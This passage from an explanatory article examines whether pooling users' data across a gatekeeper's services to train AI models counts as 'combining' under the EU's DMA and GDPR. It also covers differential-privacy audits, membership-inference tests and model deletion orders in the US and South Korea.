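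Pesch's reading seems the most accurate. European Commission minutes describe the decision as concerning the use of personal data for targeted ads. The passages commentators quote from the published text deal with business models, profits, consent and the need for a specific choice. Even the Cologne judges wrote that they could not tell from their excerpt whether its description of combining was exhaustive. The decision therefore supports the judges on the undisputed point that linking one person's data across services counts as combining.

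Torraco and Brogi's point, if correct, addresses only half of the court's reasoning. It undermines the argument that lawmakers were not thinking about AI, but a ban that applies regardless of purpose can still be limited to cases where the company links records.

Meta also reportedly told the court that Commission staff had confirmed the narrow reading. A lawyer at Taylor Wessing asked the Commission for any such statements, but its competition department refused to release them, according to the correspondence in *All material relating to interpretation of the DMA* (Schmalenberger). He argued that a general reading of a law is not a business secret. The Commission issued its final response on 31 July 2025, but it does not appear to have published its view on whether pooling data for training counts as combining it.

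### A separate model for each service?

If pooling did count as combining, gatekeepers would need consent for it, because the DMA excludes legitimate interest. Shortly before the ruling, the legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez wrote in Wolters Kluwer's *The Regulation that Cried Wolf* that a gatekeeper might then have to train a separate model for each service, offer Europeans weaker models, or use another company's model, as Apple has done by building ChatGPT into its devices. She doubts that a company could collect valid consent from so many people.

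At least some companies can keep their services' data separate. Microsoft told the Commission that the AI features on LinkedIn, its professional network, use only LinkedIn's data and that it had kept European members' data out of training. Meta would lose more by separating its networks, because public posts are the main training data it has that rivals lack. It is uncertain how much these posts improve a model, and Pesch suspects that even Meta doesn't know.

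Torraco and Brogi worry that the narrow reading gives gatekeepers an incentive to label their data "de-identified" to escape the ban, even if the process is easy to reverse. An authority could reduce that risk by testing whether the company's own staff can match posts across services, as the greyhound example suggests they often could.

### Auditing a single number

Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, proposes that regulators check one measurable quantity, ε (epsilon), instead of trying to track every combination of data. According to Stanford Computational Antitrust, which published the article, a company would be presumed to comply if ε were between 2 and 8.

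Epsilon (ε) comes from *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one person's data. Including Ingrid's data can raise or lower the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, though practical versions allow a tiny probability of failure. A smaller ε means more protection and usually a less capable model.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Ingrid's posts were in the training set, and then studies the model. With ε at 2, the odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. With ε at 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 1, or 99.97 per cent. These are worst cases, and attackers usually learn far less from real models, but the guarantee at the upper end of the range still rules out very little.

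The value of ε also depends on what the company counts as one person. If it protects each account with an ε of 4 and Ingrid has an account on both networks, her guarantee as a person is weaker, with an ε of 8. To guarantee her an ε below 8, the company would have to know which two accounts are hers or assume that everyone has several.

The more serious difficulty is that ε measures what a model might reveal about an individual, while Article 5(2) also aims to limit a gatekeeper's advantage over rivals. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn general patterns, which provide much of that advantage. Ribera Martínez partly answers this by arguing that the advantage may be smaller in AI markets, because a model's performance drifts as the world changes and more data do not simply feed back into a better product. If so, a test focused on leaks would miss less of the advantage that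 Article 5(2) aims to limit.

### What the draft guidelines leave unsaid

The draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR, which the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published in October 2025, do not address AI training. In Wolters Kluwer's *Great Expectations Placed on the Draft of the EDPB-EC's Joint Guidelines*, Ribera Martínez calls this a missed opportunity, since gatekeepers are already building AI features into services that the DMA covers.

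The draft contains one hint that its rules could cover AI training. Developing services is among the purposes that need their own opt-in, and training a model is a way of developing a service. But this helps only once someone has decided that pooling data counts as combining or cross-use.

SCiDA, a group of competition scholars from Exeter, Düsseldorf and Leiden, asked for an explicit answer in its response to the draft guidelines. The University of Exeter's *Digital markets and data protection guidelines “silence” on AI training* reports that the group wants the guidelines to require consent before a gatekeeper combines data from its core platform services to train a general-purpose model. It also wants rivals to have access to data, with privacy safeguards, so they can build their own models. Consent would let Ingrid choose whether her posts are used this way. Giving rivals access would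 send data about her to more companies, so the safeguards would have to do more than remove her name.

The final version does not appear to have come out. In May 2026 the board's chair still called the text a draft, in a letter about the search data that Google must share with rivals (Talus, 2026). She warned that the measures for anonymizing those data might not be enough in other settings, so a gatekeeper cannot assume that the same measures would make a training set anonymous.

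The two bodies are also considering broader guidance on privacy and competition law, but they are still at the stage of asking questions. One topic the EDPB (2026) circulated for an October meeting with companies and other interested parties is how a dominant company's accumulation of data should affect a case under privacy law.

The Commission tried to settle the GDPR side of the issue in November 2025 by proposing the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments. The package would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. It would also allow special-category data that remain in a training set despite the company's steps to keep them out. According to Freshfields, it would let more companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in their models. Parliament and the member states have to agree on the changes, which do not appear to have become law.

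The proposal makes an exception where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent. Article 5(2) arguably does, so the package would strengthen Meta's position under the GDPR, but the meaning of "combine" would matter as much as before.

### When a model contains no personal data

In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission, with Meta's plans in mind, asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models. The board's answer, Opinion 28/2024, came in December. It accepted that a company's legitimate interest can justify training if the company passes the usual tests of necessity and balance against people's rights. It also found that a trained model can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant.

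Copyright law has moved in a similar direction. The Cologne judges had remarked that an AI system is not a data archive, though they accepted that models sometimes memorise. In November 2025 a Munich court held that texts a language model has memorised are copies stored in the model (LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025)). It established the memorisation by giving the model simple prompts and comparing the output with the originals. That method works best for texts that are widely available online, unlike Ingrid's posts.

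Under the opinion, authorities can fine a company that trained a model unlawfully and order it to delete the data, or even the model if deleting the data is not enough. But if the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not by itself make later uses unlawful.

The shop learned from pharmacy customers' data how often people with a heart-rhythm disorder buy a blood-pressure cuff. A model consisting of a few such rates reveals nothing about any of those customers, so it would very probably count as anonymous. The company would need a legal ground to apply the model to Ingrid, but she could not challenge that use on the ground that the model was built from prescriptions the company had no right to use. The GDPR can therefore restrict a huge language model that has memorised a few posts more than it can restrict a small scoring model that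 could raise her premium.

### Orders to destroy a model

South Korea's privacy regulator went further in January 2025, when it ordered Alipay to destroy a small model built from personal data. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay used the data to build the model, which scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for a payment. Apple wanted the scores because it bundles small purchases into one charge, but the data included people who had no Apple device. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly 4 million dollars).

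The case resembles data combination under one owner, because a company in Alipay's group held a large minority stake in Kakao Pay. But the data moved from one company to another, so there were transfers for investigators to find.

In the US, the FTC has obtained several *model deletion orders*. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed in 2021 to delete the face recognition models it had trained on customers' photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built from data that its app for children had collected without parental permission. In 2023 Amazon's doorbell camera business, Ring, agreed to delete models derived from videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

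All three cases ended in settlements, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have imposed the deletion on a company that resisted. Each case also involved data from a single service. The FTC objected to how the company had obtained or used the data, and none of the orders treated combining data from several services as unlawful in itself.

### Why deletion is hard to apply

Retraining costs grow with the size of the model. Suppose a company spends 200 million dollars training a general model, and unlawfully pooled posts make up 1 per cent of the material. An order to destroy the model would cost the company the full 200 million, although the posts account for only about 2 million of the training cost. European authorities must keep their measures proportionate, so they would probably look for a milder one. Destroying a small scoring model, by contrast, may have little effect, because the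 company can retrain it in an afternoon. If the company has similar data that it collected lawfully, the new model may be almost identical.

A company can reduce the retraining needed to delete someone's data by training several partial models on separate slices of data and averaging their answers. With 20 slices, removing one person's data means retraining one partial model. Removing ten people whose data is scattered at random means retraining about eight on average, so the saving shrinks quickly as more people are removed. If each slice held data from only one service, an order to delete Instagram data would leave the Facebook slices untouched, but no partial model could learn from both services, which was the reason for pooling the data.

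*Derived models* learn from another model instead of from the original data. Destroying Meta's advertising model GEM, for example, would leave much of what it learned in the smaller models that select ads. Lists of numbers describing customers also remain after the model that produced them is destroyed. An order has to name these models and lists, but the company may be the only one that knows they exist. If a company has published a model for anyone to download, as Meta has done with many versions of Llama, no order to the company can retrieve the copies.

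The authority must first prove what the model was trained on. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than new text, so a statistical test can help detect it. Suppose the test flags 10 per cent of posts that were in the training set and 5 per cent of posts that were not. If it flags one of Ingrid's posts, and the post was equally likely beforehand to have been used or not, the probability that the company used it is only 67 per cent. Across 10,000 posts, the test would flag about 1,000 if the company had used them all and about 500 if it had used none, and chance would rarely shift either number by more than 60. An authority can therefore prove that a company used a whole collection more easily than a customer can prove that it used her posts.

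The test requires comparable posts that the company certainly did not train on, and a company that has trained on everything may have none. Written records are better evidence. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template includes a question about whether they used data from their other services. The summary would show that a company had pooled data, but not whose data it was.

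### How the rules apply to each method

The dispute over "combining" is narrower for the other ways of joining data. A shared user model like Naver's learns from matched records of the same person, so it combines data even under the Cologne reading. A model trained on data from both services without matching each person's records would be closer to Meta's case.

Run-time retrieval also links one person's records, even if only briefly. A user who turns it on may have consented, but the draft guidelines suggest that one permission can cover several services only if they all serve the same purpose.

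In the table, "untested" means that no authority or court appears to have ruled on the point.

| Rule | Record join | Shared user model | Pooled training set | Run-time retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of dominance, as in the German Facebook case | Applies | Probably applies, since it describes account holders | Untested | Untested; a real choice would probably satisfy it |
| Google's Fitbit commitments, until 2030 | Apply to ads; most other services need the user's agreement | Same as for a record join | Disputed, unless the model serves ads | User must agree |
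| GDPR: legal ground | Applies | Applies | Applies to training, but not to running an anonymous model | Applies |
| GDPR: special-category data | Applies | Applies if the numbers can reveal a sensitive trait | Disputed; in Cologne, only after a request for removal | Applies |
| DMA, Article 5(2) | Applies if a listed service is involved | Applies if a listed service is involved | Disputed | Applies if a listed service is involved |
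| California's opt-out from sharing | Applies only to ads, and not within one brand | Applies only to ads, and not within one brand | Does not reach general training | Does not reach answers to the user's own questions |
| Model deletion orders | Authorities can order the profile deleted instead | Possible; the Alipay order is the closest precedent | Untested on a large general model | Does not reach it, because no new model results |
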